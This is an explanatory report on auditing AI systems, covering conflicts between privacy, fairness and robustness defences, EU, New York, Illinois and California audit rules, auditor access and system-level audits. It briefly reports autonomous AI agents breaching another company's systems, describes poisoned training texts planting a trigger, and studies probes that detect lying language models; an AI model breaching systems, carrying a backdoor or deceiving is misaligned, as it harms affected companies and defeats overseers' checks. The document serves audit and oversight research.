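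The protection disappeared as the number of poisoned texts grew. With 673, the trigger worked half the time despite DP-SGD, and with 3,367 it worked 98.6% of the time. DP-SGD limits the influence of each record, but thousands of records that push the model in the same direction still have a large combined effect. A test with a single number of poisoned texts could have made DP-SGD look excellent or useless, depending on the number chosen.

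Other interactions were small or unclear. Adversarial training hardly changed how well an attacker could infer people's race or sex from a model trained on census data, and the results on photographs of faces were inconsistent. Waheed and his co-authors conclude that the strength and direction of these effects depend so much on the dataset, model and settings that people have to measure them directly. Their library cannot yet test two defences together if both act during training, as adversarial training and DP-SGD do, though a hospital worried about both tampering and leaks would need to know how those two interact.

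*Landseer* (Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2026) tested defences in combination. Of the 35 defences it surveyed, 11 had no public code and six more failed to run because of bugs. It got 11 working and tried about 700 combinations on one standard set of small photographs. Defences applied before or during training interfered with the others in their combination more than 95% of the time. That figure counts improvements as interference too, so it is less bad than it sounds.

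The timing of a defence could change the result. Removing suspicious records before adversarial training made both defences work better, but cleaning up the network afterwards conflicted with it. The main results include no fairness defence, so they do not show how one would affect the rest of a system.

Studies of the same pair can also disagree. Cresswell cites research in which DP-SGD made explanations much less faithful across many kinds of networks and data, but Landseer found no conflict between DP-SGD and explanations. The studies used different methods and data, and the hospital could not tell from either what would happen to its own classifier.

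### Evidence that privacy and fairness can coexist

Some of these conflicts come from a particular training method and may disappear with a better one. *Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning* (Yaghini, Menart and colleagues, 2025) trains networks for privacy and fairness at once. Ordinary DP-SGD handles each record separately, but a fairness requirement depends on how the network treats a whole group. The paper's method therefore counts the network's answers in each group at every step, adds noise to the counts to protect individuals, and uses the results to correct the training.

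A network with privacy protection (ε = 1) classified photographs of celebrities with 90% accuracy, and its rates of positive answers for the two groups differed by 10 percentage points. A network without privacy protection reached 95% accuracy. The researchers conclude that conflicts between privacy and fairness "may be less significant than previously believed".

This result does not refute the one on handwritten digits, because the two studies measured different things. Yaghini and colleagues equalised how often the network gave a positive answer across groups, and a network can do that while making many more mistakes in one group. A 2023 study by Leonard Berrada and colleagues, which Yaghini and colleagues also discuss, is more direct counter-evidence. It compared error rates and found no major conflict between privacy and fairness in private networks that performed well on new data. The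 20-point loss for the digit 8 is therefore best read as a warning that DP-SGD can cause such losses, not as evidence that privacy generally requires them.

### Separate audits of one frozen version

Suppose five teams, without communicating, test version 3 of the chest-scan classifier with the same weights, software and alert threshold. If the classifier passes every test, it has all the properties they tested, to whatever degree of confidence the tests allow. Adversarial training may have increased leakage during development, but the privacy team measured the leakage in version 3 itself. Interactions between the aspects are therefore no reason to doubt the teams' results.

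Requiring a version to pass all five tests does not increase the risk of a false pass, but it does increase the risk of a false failure. If each test has at most a 5% chance of passing a version that lacks the property it tests for, a version that lacks even one property has at most a 5% chance of passing all five, because it must pass the test for that property. If each test wrongly fails one good version in ten, and the tests are independent, a version that is good in every respect passes all five only 59% of the time.

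The teams still know only about the properties they tested. The fairness team might find equal miss rates for groups A and B on clear scans, and the robustness team might find an overall miss rate of 2% on blurred ones. If group B supplies 5% of the urgent scans, the classifier could be missing 1.5% of blurred urgent scans in group A and 11.5% in group B. Both teams' results would be correct, but neither team measured group B's miss rate on blurred scans. Either team could find the problem with one more test, if someone thought to ask for it.

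Because the aspects interact, a repair made between separate audits can invalidate the earlier one. Suppose version 3 passes its fairness audit in January, and a privacy audit in March finds that it leaks. The company retrains it with DP-SGD and releases version 4, which leaks less but misses more of group B's urgent scans. The hospital now has a fairness report on version 3 and a privacy report on version 4, but no version has passed both audits. If the company then gives group B's scans extra weight to restore fairness, it may invalidate the ε claimed for version 4.

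One team doing all five audits could make the same mistake if it kept its old results after each repair. It can avoid this by stating in every report exactly which version it tested, and by repeating the tests on the final version. Some tests are easy to repeat, such as running the new version on scans that already have a reliable diagnosis. Testing a claimed ε takes more work because the auditor has to take part in the training, so it makes sense to settle the training method before doing the privacy audit.

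Thresholds set by separate teams can also be hard to meet together. One team might require an ε of no more than 7, and another might require that accuracy differ by no more than five points between groups. In the experiment with handwritten digits, the network trained with DP-SGD met only the first requirement, and the network trained ordinarily met only the second. A better method might meet both, so this result does not prove the requirements incompatible.

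Some requirements are harder to reconcile. Yaghini and colleagues note that differential privacy generally makes it impossible to guarantee exact equality between groups, so they allow a small difference. They also tried to train a simple model that missed no positive cases. With a clipping limit below 12.5, the model could not meet that requirement even without added noise, although it could meet looser ones. A hospital that demanded both tight clipping and zero missed scans might reject every version the company offered. Before making such thresholds binding, the teams should test them together on at least one trained classifier.

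Separate audits can also fail when they make conflicting demands on the same data. If the privacy team tells the hospital to delete all records of patients' race, the fairness team may no longer be able to compare groups A and B. The two teams have to agree on who keeps this information, for how long, and what leaves the hospital. The fairness team may need only counts, which it can protect with the kind of noise that Yaghini and colleagues add during training. Suppose the classifier missed 60 of 300 urgent scans in group B, each from a different patient. With an ε of 1, the noise would usually change the count of 60 by no more than three, which is one percentage point of the miss rate. The sample is so small that the miss rate already has a 4.5-point margin of error. Publishing the noisy count would therefore barely affect the fairness audit, but someone at the hospital would still have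 to keep the record of which patients belong to group B.

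## Who decides what an audit covers

The chest-scan classifier may never get all five audits. The law might require only some of them, and the software company might agree to only some of the questions. An auditor with too little access cannot answer some questions even if everyone wants the answers. Each of these limits tends to leave different aspects out of the audit.

### What European law asks of high-risk systems

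The European Union's AI Act covers more of the five aspects than most laws on AI audits. Articles 9 to 15 require providers, the companies that put high-risk systems on the market, to manage risks, govern their data, document the system, keep logs, inform the organisations that use it, allow for human oversight, and make it accurate, robust and secure. These duties correspond roughly to the five aspects as follows.

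| Aspect | What Articles 9 to 15 require | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | An appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and protection against attacks such as adversarial examples (15) | What level is appropriate and how to test it |
| Interpretability | Users can interpret the output (13), and the people overseeing the system understand its limits (14) | Whether anyone can explain how the system reaches its output |
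| Privacy | Protection against attacks on confidentiality, where appropriate (15) | How much leakage from the model is acceptable |
| Fairness | A search for harmful bias in the data, and steps to correct it (10) | Which fairness measure to use and how large a gap is acceptable |
| Ethics | Management of risks to fundamental rights (9), and people who can override or stop the system (14) | Whether anyone should use the system at all |

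Other parts of the Act fill some of these gaps. The Act bans certain systems, and it requires some organisations to assess how a high-risk system would affect people's fundamental rights before they use it.

Privacy is covered least. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, describes the requirements as addressing the risks of bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, vulnerability to attack, and a lack of transparency. Membership inference could count as an attack, but the list doesn't name it, so an assessor could easily overlook it. The GDPR still protects patients' data, so the gap is in this assessment, not in European law as a whole.

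The fairness requirement focuses on data, but a classifier trained on balanced data can still miss urgent scans more often in one group than in another. Article 10 does also require providers to state what their data are meant to measure. That might have exposed the American care programme's assumption that patients' costs reflected their health.

The 2026 amendment also eases a conflict between fairness and privacy. Providers may use sensitive data, such as patients' ethnicity, to detect and correct bias if other data would not be enough. Hospitals and others that deploy high-risk systems now have the same permission but need not use it. One condition is that no other party may receive or access the data. A strict reading of this condition could prevent an outside auditor from seeing which patients belong to group B, if ethnicity defines the groups. The auditor would then have to let the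 company or the hospital run the comparison.

### Self-assessment, outside assessment and the new dates

Under Article 43 of the AI Act, providers assess their own high-risk systems, without an outside body, in nearly all the fields listed in Annex III. These fields include hiring, education, critical infrastructure and policing.

Biometric systems, such as facial recognition, are the exception. A provider may assess its own biometric system only if it has fully applied official European standards or specifications. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved for such assessments. If the police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public supervisory authority takes the notified body's place.

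A company that sells European police a tool for estimating whether someone will reoffend can do its own assessment of the tool, even though ProPublica's dispute with the developer of COMPAS was about this kind of tool. Under *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the provider checks its quality management system and then examines its technical documentation against the requirements. A careful company could learn a lot this way, but nobody independent would check its fairness measure or its test data.

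For medical devices, the assessment instead follows existing product law, with the AI Act's requirements added. European rules on medical devices generally require a notified body when software informs a diagnosis, so the chest-scan classifier would probably need one. Annex III also lists emergency triage systems, and the classifier might count as one. Under the 2026 amendment, the product-law assessment takes precedence in such overlaps, so the company could not avoid the notified body by calling its product a triage tool.

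According to the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. It can also get access to the training and test data, and it can run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory. It can ask for the trained model's parameters only after other reasonable means have failed. The assessment therefore starts from the provider's own documents, and an assessor who finds nothing suspicious there may never run the white-box attacks that would reveal a weakness.

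None of these requirements applies yet. Most were due to take effect in August 2026, but the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. Under the amendment, the requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Annex III fields and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. By August 2027, the European Commission must decide where to limit Articles 9 to 15 because the law governing a product already gives equal protection.

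Systems already on the market when the requirements take effect are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If the software company sells its first copy of version 3 in July 2028, it can keep selling identical copies to private hospitals for years without meeting the requirements. A redesigned version would lose the exemption, so the company has a reason to put off improvements.

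### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers only fairness. An employer may not use an automated tool to help choose candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. This is the group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The law does not cover age or disability. It also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

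The law doesn't require the audit to test whether the tool finds good employees, resists manipulation or protects candidates' data. A tool that picked candidates at random would do very well in the audit, because its impact ratios would be close to 1 in any large sample.

In 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues reported that 155 student investigators had checked 391 employers for compliance with the law. Only 18 had published an audit and 13 had published the notice to candidates. The investigators could not conclude that the others had broken the law, because it applies only to tools that largely determine the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether their tools do. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance". Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, the traditional American threshold. Employers with worse results may have decided that the law did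 not apply to them.

Enforcement has also been weak. New York State's comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Employers could therefore avoid an audit either by deciding that their tool was exempt or by ignoring the law, since they probably wouldn't be caught.

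### Auditing AI developers in Illinois and California

Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of the companies that build the most advanced AI. Under the law, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, large developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California and New York already required these developers to publish their safety plans. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from self-reporting to independent verification.

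The auditor mainly judges the developer against a document that the developer writes. According to Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, the audit checks whether the developer complies with its own "Frontier AI Framework". LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists topics the framework must address, including how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its systems from attack, governs itself and handles the risks of using its own models internally. But a developer can pass more easily by promising less in its framework, and the same problem arises with AstraZeneca, which wrote its own ethical principles.

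The Illinois law's scope is almost the opposite of New York City's. DLA Piper (2026) finds it very similar to the California and New York State laws apart from the audits, and all three concentrate on catastrophic risk. California defines this as the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. A language model that gave worse medical advice to one ethnic group could harm far more than 50 people in separate incidents without meeting that definition. The Illinois law also doesn't cover the company behind the chest-scan classifier, because that company doesn't build frontier models.

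The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. The audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even $3 million is small for a company that spends billions on a data centre, so the published report may be the stronger incentive.

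California has concentrated on regulating auditors. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes two laws that the governor signed in September. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813 provides for a new kind of assessor, the "independent verification organization". An analysis for the California State Assembly compares these organisations to super-auditors that can judge whether a system exceeds the minimum legal requirements. Such laws could improve the quality of audits, but a register of auditors does not determine whether anyone asks them to assess privacy or fairness.

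In July 2026, members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits of frontier AI companies. Such audits would require some agreement on what to look for. In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, the Center for Democracy and Technology (2026), a civil liberties group in Washington, finds little agreement about which risks matter most or how they might arise. If lawmakers can't agree on criteria, they may be tempted to let developers write them.

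### Questions agreed with the auditee

Where no law sets the scope of an audit, the auditor and the organization being audited usually negotiate it. In 2021, Christo Wilson and colleagues published an audit of pymetrics, a company whose computer games employers use to screen job candidates. Pymetrics paid for the audit, and some of its staff co-authored the paper. The arrangement gave the researchers from Northeastern University access to source code and data that outsiders rarely see.

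The researchers and Pymetrics agreed on the audit's questions beforehand. The company claimed that it tested each screening model before use and rejected any that selected one group at less than 80% of the rate of another. The researchers examined whether the code did this, whether the models used race or sex as inputs, whether the check could be bypassed, whether safeguards existed against human error and misconduct, and whether the company's assumptions about its data were sound. They found that the checks largely worked as described.

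The audit of pymetrics did not examine whether the company's games identify people who will be good at the job. Manish Raghavan, a computer scientist who studies hiring tools, told *MIT Technology Review* that the audit seemed to check whether pymetrics did what it said, not whether it did the right thing. An employer or a rejected candidate might care more about the second question. Still, the paper stated its limits, and a narrow audit with access to the code can be more useful than a broad one based on interviews.

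A company being audited has more reason to restrict the questions after something has gone wrong. In 2026, autonomous agents from OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) summarises the terms of the only outside investigation, which METR carried out. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

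That amounts to 18 working days, compared with about 140 for METR's later assessment of Anthropic and 250 for the audit of AstraZeneca. A short investigation can still produce a useful account of what happened. But the seven questions were fixed before the investigators had seen the evidence, so they could not cover everything the evidence might suggest. Without access to the model, the investigators also could not test whether it would behave the same way again.

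California requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents". Goyal and colleagues explain that the definition centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The breach did not meet this definition. When an incident falls outside the legal definition, the company involved has much more say over what an investigator may examine.

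### How much access each question needs

Auditors usually ask for more access to the model, and companies usually resist. Goyal and colleagues treat access as only part of the problem, because an auditor also needs data and computing power. Cen and Alur had argued earlier that an audit requires at least black-box access. Goyal and colleagues measure what further access adds and whether more data or computing power could replace it.

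The researchers simulated an auditor with a probe, a small neural network trained to carry out one audit task using whatever the auditor can see. They varied three resources:

- access, from the system's final answer alone to its numerical scores and then its hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output;
- data, meaning how many queries the auditor can make;
- computing power, measured by the number of parameters in the probe.

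Researchers trained probes for every combination of resources and recorded how well each probe did. If two combinations did equally well, an auditor could trade one resource for another. The method needs complete access and known correct answers, so it is meant for researchers planning future audits, not for auditors conducting them.

In the first task, the probe estimated a classifier's fairness gap, here the difference between its average predictions for two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on invented data, rewarding the gap in some and penalising it in others to produce a wide range of gaps. In the second, a dishonest developer sometimes replaced the classifier's answer to a query with its answer to a similar input from the opposite class. The probe had to detect these swaps, which could make a biased classifier look fair. In the third, the probe had to tell whether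 a language model was lying, using transcripts from four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters that had been told either to be truthful or to deceive.

| | Fairness gap | Swapped answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Average error (lower is better) | Area under the curve (0.5 is chance) | Area under the curve (0.5 is chance) |
| More access | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 | Rises by 0.13 with the first visible hidden layer, then hardly at all |
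| More data | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes | Helps up to about 100 queries per classifier | Rises by 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them |
| More computing power | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 | Rarely helps | Rises by at most 0.035 with the most data |

The fairness result makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the classifier's outputs, and an auditor can already see those outputs. The main problem is having too few cases. Suppose the hospital's auditor compares how often the classifier flags scans from groups A and B, and both rates are near 50%. With 50 scans from each group, the standard error of the difference is √(0.25/50 + 0.25/50), or 10 percentage points. Reducing it to one point takes 5,000 scans from each group, whether or not the auditor can read the classifier's weights.

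Given only the final answer, the probe detected swapped answers no better than chance, however much data it had, because a yes or no can't be traced to the input that produced it. Adding the raw score raised the area under the curve by 0.08 on average, and adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added another 0.05, probably because it retains details of the input that later layers discard. With all of these included, the average was 0.69, which is still far from reliable, though it includes probes with very little data.

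In detecting lies, a probe with 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer scored 0.92, slightly better than a probe with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, which scored 0.90. With 3,000 transcripts and the hidden layer, a probe scored 0.98. The benefit of access also depended on the model. Probes that used only the text of the replies scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral's model, so a rule based on tests of Gemma could require too little access for Mistral's.

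Access helped much less with unfamiliar lies. The best-equipped probes averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on but only 0.67 on other kinds, such as a model's denial that it knows the answer to a harmful question. On one kind, they scored close to chance for two of the models. More data often made performance on new lies slightly worse, and more access sometimes did too. The probes had probably learned to detect signs of an instruction to lie, which are absent when a model deceives for another reason. An auditor looking for deception that nobody planned cannot assume that probes that score well on instructed lies will detect it.

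The first two tasks used tiny classifiers with only five input features, so the exact numbers should not be applied to a hospital's product. A better probe might also do more with the same resources. But the size of the system doesn't change the explanation for the fairness result, or the fact that an answer alone doesn't show which input it came from. Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules should specify access, data and computing power together for each audit purpose.

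The same reasoning applies to the contract between the hospital and the software company. If the company allows only queries, the auditor can still measure fairness, provided the hospital supplies enough scans. But testing resistance to attack thoroughly may require the weights, checking a claimed ε requires taking part in the training, and an ethics-based audit requires documents and interviews. An auditor with only black-box access therefore cannot keep a promise to audit all five aspects. The parties should either extend the access or list in the report the questions that the auditor could not investigate without it.

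### Proof without disclosure

Companies often refuse to give auditors access because they want to protect trade secrets or patients' data. They can sometimes answer an auditor's question with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets one party convince another that a statement is true without disclosing anything else.

Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, write the statement as *C*(*x*, *w*) = *y*. *C* is a calculation that both sides agree on, *x* is an input the auditor knows, *w* is the company's secret and *y* is the result. The proof shows that the company has a *w* that makes the equation true. An audit of the chest-scan classifier could use it like this:

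1. The company publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of version 3's weights, which commits it to that version without revealing the weights.
2. The auditor sends a set of scans.
3. The company returns each answer with a proof that the weights matching the fingerprint produced it from that scan.
4. The auditor checks the proofs and counts the errors.

A company that swapped the answer to one scan for the answer to another could not produce a valid proof. The proof would protect the auditor against this trick better than seeing the hidden layers did in the experiment, and the auditor would not need to see any of those layers. Researchers have also used such proofs to check how a model was trained, and to verify fairness measures without revealing the model or its data.

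The proofs take a lot of computation. Scaramuzza and colleagues find full zero-knowledge auditing best suited to audits on request, and describe methods that need less computation because they prove only a random sample of answers. The proofs also cover only what someone can express as a calculation. A proof can establish that version 3 missed 12 of 600 scans, but not that those scans resemble the hospital's patients or that the radiologists labelled them correctly. The hospital still has to check that the version it installs matches the fingerprint.

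### The model and the system around it

Most tests examine a model, but the harm usually comes from a whole system. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Rismani and colleagues, which found that 57.3% of the measures used to assess responsible AI target the model and only 3% the full system. A hospital could therefore commission every standard test of its classifier and learn almost nothing about the software that orders the queue.

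Davis and colleagues compare this with the Boeing 737 MAX 8. Two of these aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had updated the control software without adequately reviewing how it worked with the rest of the aircraft, and pilots had no training for the errors it could cause. The danger came from how the software, aircraft and pilots worked together, so checking the software alone would not have been enough.

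Aviation has had dedicated audits of such interactions since the 1960s. Independent auditors follow a recognised standard and test for faults at the level where they occur, so a fault in the whole system requires a test of the whole system. The comparison with AI is useful but a little uncomfortable for its supporters, because the crashes happened in an industry that already had these audits. American regulators had left much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. A requirement to examine the whole system helps only if someone independent enforces it and repeats the examination after an update.

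Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents and kept 58 to find out how AI audits deal with these interactions. They distinguish three kinds. Components inside one system can fail to work together, for example when the hospital's software changes the format of a scan before it reaches the classifier. A system can fit badly with its surroundings, as when radiologists misunderstand its flags. And two AI systems can interact, for instance if a language model summarises a patient's history and a second program uses the summary to estimate risk.

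Few of the 58 documents would much help an auditor with such problems. About two-thirds proposed a method instead of applying an existing one, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. Only 10.3% assessed whether the connected parts were compatible, and 6.9% assessed whether it was clear who had the authority to make decisions. When one company's AI system was built on another company's general-purpose model, the two companies rarely worked together on the audit.

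Some auditors also claim more than they measured. Davis and colleagues criticise DeGrave and colleagues for describing the melanoma classifiers they studied as AI systems while reporting only model-level measures, such as sensitivity. The criticism of the wording is fair, but DeGrave and colleagues still found what the classifiers relied on, which a test of the whole clinic might have missed. A hospital needs both kinds of evidence, and a report on the classifier alone should not have a title that suggests it covers the whole clinic.

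Access also limits this part of the scope. Nearly three-quarters of the audits in the review used an internal approach, and Davis and colleagues suggest that insiders play such large roles because they have the necessary access. But even insiders may not be able to examine a supplier's product. Davis and colleagues cite the case of Belo, an Argentine financial company that suddenly lost access to Anthropic's Claude. The loss disrupted more than 60 accounts, and Belo's only recourse was an online form. The hospital that uses a language model to draft letters could face the same problem, and testing the model would not reveal it. An auditor could ask what happens to patients' letters if the supplier cuts off the service, or run a drill with the service switched off. Neither requires access to the model, but the audit's scope must include the hospital.

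## When fairness and ethics are left out of an audit

Auditors sometimes leave out an aspect deliberately and explain why. A German white paper from May 2022, the second in the series *Towards Auditable AI Systems*, did this for fairness, data privacy and ethics. In it, Berghoff and colleagues wrote up the ten talks from an October 2021 workshop held by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the TÜV association of technical inspection companies, and Fraunhofer HHI, a research institute in Berlin.

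### The Certification Readiness Matrix

The white paper does not audit any system. Its authors estimate how well existing methods would allow someone to audit one, and they present the results in a table called the Certification Readiness Matrix. The rows are the phases of a system's life, from planning and data collection to operation, together with its place in an organisation, a use case and the physical world. The columns are seven aspects:

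- security, which means resistance to attacks, including attacks on privacy;
- safety, or the protection of people, organisations and property from harm;
- performance on the relevant measures;
- robustness to natural changes in the inputs;
- interpretability and explainability;
- traceability, or records of the design decisions, data, models and operation;
- risk management.

Each cell can have a score from 0 (not auditable) to 10 (fully auditable). Berghoff and colleagues scored the application in each talk and kept the highest score for each cell to show what was possible in principle, so the matrix is optimistic. One talk presented a lane-keeping system with a control network of only 19 artificial neurons, and researchers could identify what each neuron did. If that network earned an 8 for interpretability and a large image classifier earned a 2, the matrix would show only the 8, which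 would not help a hospital that uses a large image classifier.

The authors based the scores on their experience and intuition, and warned readers not to overrate them. The broad pattern is still plausible. Traceability and risk management scored highest, and performance scored fairly well, because auditors could adapt methods from conventional software. Security, safety, robustness and interpretability scored lower, and the authors thought breakthroughs that would make them fully auditable were unlikely in the near future.

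They planned to work out proper scoring rules within a year and then update the matrix, but no later version seems to have appeared. BSI's overview page, *Artificial Intelligence*, lists only the white papers of 2021 and 2022. BSI has since taken a different route, and in July 2026 it published a draft audit framework for trustworthy AI, known as A5, with comments invited until the end of August. usd's *A5* (2026), a summary by a security firm, describes the first criteria as a baseline for any technology or application.

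### Where the white paper draws the line

Berghoff and colleagues cover only the draft AI Act's security and safety requirements, which they describe as "technical in nature" and open to objective assessment. They exclude bias, data privacy and human oversight as "user-focused fundamental ethical questions". They add that these are also very important, so someone has to cover them elsewhere.

The two lists do not differ very clearly in how objectively their items can be measured. An auditor can count missed scans in groups A and B as objectively as missed scans among blurred images. Interpretability is on the technical list, but it cannot be measured with a comparably simple count. Even human oversight can be partly measured, for instance by how often radiologists overrule a wrong flag.

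The matrix lists privacy attacks under security, while the paper excludes data privacy as an ethical question. One sensible reading is that a security team would test whether an attacker can extract patients' records from the classifier, and someone else would check whether the company had the right to use those records. But records can also leak without an attack, for example if the hospital's language model puts a former patient's diagnosis into a letter to someone else. The security and data protection teams could each consider this the other's responsibility. They have to agree beforehand which of them tests for accidental leaks, or neither may do it.

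### Postponed, assigned or omitted

When an auditor writes that "fairness was out of scope," they may plan to examine it later, may have handed it to someone else, or may have dropped it. A postponed audit needs a date, and one handed to someone else needs a named person or body that has accepted the job. If fairness has been dropped, nobody will examine it, and a reader of the report may not notice.

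The white paper's wording loosely fits the first two. It describes the matrix as easy to extend to bias and data privacy, which sounds like postponing the work without setting a date. The phrase "covered elsewhere" suggests that someone else is responsible for these topics, but the paper doesn't say who. It could have cited a catalogue that Fraunhofer IAIS, a sister institute near Bonn, had published in German in July 2021. The catalogue covers both fairness and data protection, and its lead author, Maximilian Poretschkin, had helped write the first white paper in the series.

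This vagueness does little harm in a survey of methods, because no patient's safety depends on it. BSI also filled much of the gap later. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Office for Information Security released whitepaper titled Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, BSI published a paper in July 2025 that describes 11 types of bias and 13 ways to reduce them. d-fine's *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance* explains that BSI's test criteria for AI in finance include fairness as one of ten areas. In hindsight, BSI had postponed the subject by about three years, but a hospital that starts using a classifier next month cannot wait that long to learn how the classifier treats group B.

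### Reasons to audit them separately

The white paper's stated reason for leaving out fairness and ethics is that technical criteria are more objective. Two competent teams that count missed scans should get the same number, but they might disagree about whether the classifier is fair. That disagreement could then cast doubt on the whole audit, including the results nobody disputes.

However, only part of a fairness audit is open to dispute in this way. DIN Media's *Fairness of AI-based applications in the financial sector* describes a German specification based on the premise that fairness has no universal definition. The specification therefore sets out a process for choosing a measure, justifying it and dealing with the results. Two auditors who disagree about fairness could still agree on whether a bank had followed that process. Technical criteria also involve value judgements. If the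 hospital requires the classifier to detect 90% of urgent scans, someone has decided that missing one in ten is tolerable.

An audit that covers both technical and ethical questions needs several specialists, because an engineer who can attack a neural network may know nothing about discrimination law or how to interview patients. This difference in skills is an argument for separate audits, but the specialists can also work on the same one. A talk at the 2021 workshop described such a combined audit. TÜV Austria, whose staff were among the white paper's authors, had applied its own audit catalogue to an app for detecting skin cancer. The catalogue has parts on secure software, functional requirements, and ethics and privacy, and using it revealed problems with personal data and with bias in the data. Ethics and data protection are still one of the catalogue's three pillars, according to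 a TÜV Austria press release (2025).

Feasibility is a better argument for separation. If the law or a hospital's policy demanded a complete audit before complete methods existed, there would probably be no audit. At the time of the workshop, TÜV Austria could certify only low-risk applications that had learned from labelled examples. Broad catalogues can also be hard to use. Autischer, Kowald and Waxnegger (2025) ran into practical difficulties when they tried to certify a publicly available AI system with the Fraunhofer IAIS catalogue.

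If feasibility decided the order of work, many fairness checks would come first. The white paper rates robustness and interpretability among the hardest aspects to audit. To compare miss rates between two groups, an auditor needs only reliable diagnoses and a record of each patient's group. An ethics-based audit takes more time and people, so there is more reason to handle it separately than there is for basic fairness counts.

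### Reasons to keep them together

Readers may mistake a pass on a narrow audit for general approval. A hospital manager who hears that the classifier "passed its audit" is unlikely to ask what the audit covered. A report can reduce this risk by stating the audit's scope in its title and conclusion, as Owotogbe and colleagues want robustness auditors to do, but this doesn't help patients who see only a label.

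The second audit may also never take place. Once the classifier is in use and the company has been paid, neither the company nor the hospital has much reason to look for further problems. A contract can address this by making the final payment, or use beyond a trial, depend on the remaining audits. Because the audited aspects affect one another, repairing one can also invalidate earlier results for another. Separate teams can avoid this by testing the same version and repeating tests when it changes.

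These problems are all manageable with good reporting and contracts. A harder problem is that a technical audit that leaves out fairness may give misleading results even on the technical question it was meant to answer.

### How 75% becomes 93%

Suppose the hospital requires the classifier to detect at least 90% of urgent cases, and an auditor tests it on 2,000 urgent patients.

| | Urgent patients | Detected | Missed | Detection rate |
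|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1,800 | 1,710 | 90 | 95% |
| Group B | 200 | 150 | 50 | 75% |
| Both groups | 2,000 | 1,860 | 140 | 93% |

The classifier exceeds the passing mark by three points, although it misses one in four urgent patients in group B. That group accounts for 10% of the patients and 36% of the misses.

The overall rate *r* is an average in which each group counts in proportion to its size. If *w* is group B's share of the urgent patients, then

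*r* = (1 − *w*) × *r*_A + *w* × *r*_B

The smaller a group is, the less its results affect the overall rate, and the harder it is to detect poor performance in that group from the overall rate alone. Suppose group B makes up 10% of urgent patients (*w* = 0.1). If the classifier found 95% of urgent patients in group A, its rate for group B could fall to 45% before the overall rate dropped below 90%. If it found every urgent patient in group A, it could miss every one in group B and still reach exactly 90%.

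The average can also mislead when the hospital compares two versions of the system. Suppose an update raises detection to 97% in group A and lowers it to 65% in group B. The overall rate rises from 93% to 93.8%, so an auditor who saw only that figure would recommend the update.

Chance does not plausibly explain the gap in the table. With 200 patients, the 95% margin of error around group B's 75% is about six points, so its true rate is almost certainly well below 90%. A much smaller sample could not rule out chance, so an audit has to include enough patients from each group, which usually means collecting proportionally more scans from small groups.

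### Whether subgroup errors are a fairness question

In the first white paper, Berghoff and colleagues warned that a system might do better on average but much worse for a subgroup, and gave skin cancer detection in Black patients as an example. They were discussing how much risk of failure is acceptable in a system that cannot be perfect, so they treated this as a question of safety and performance. A year later, the second white paper put bias out of scope. Applied strictly, that exclusion would have removed the subgroup check that the first paper had called for.

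Suppose group B consisted of scans from the bedside machine. Engineers would call its 75% detection rate a performance fault and would not send the problem to an ethics committee. The same rate is also a performance fault when group B consists of people, because the claim that the classifier detects 90% of urgent cases is false for them.

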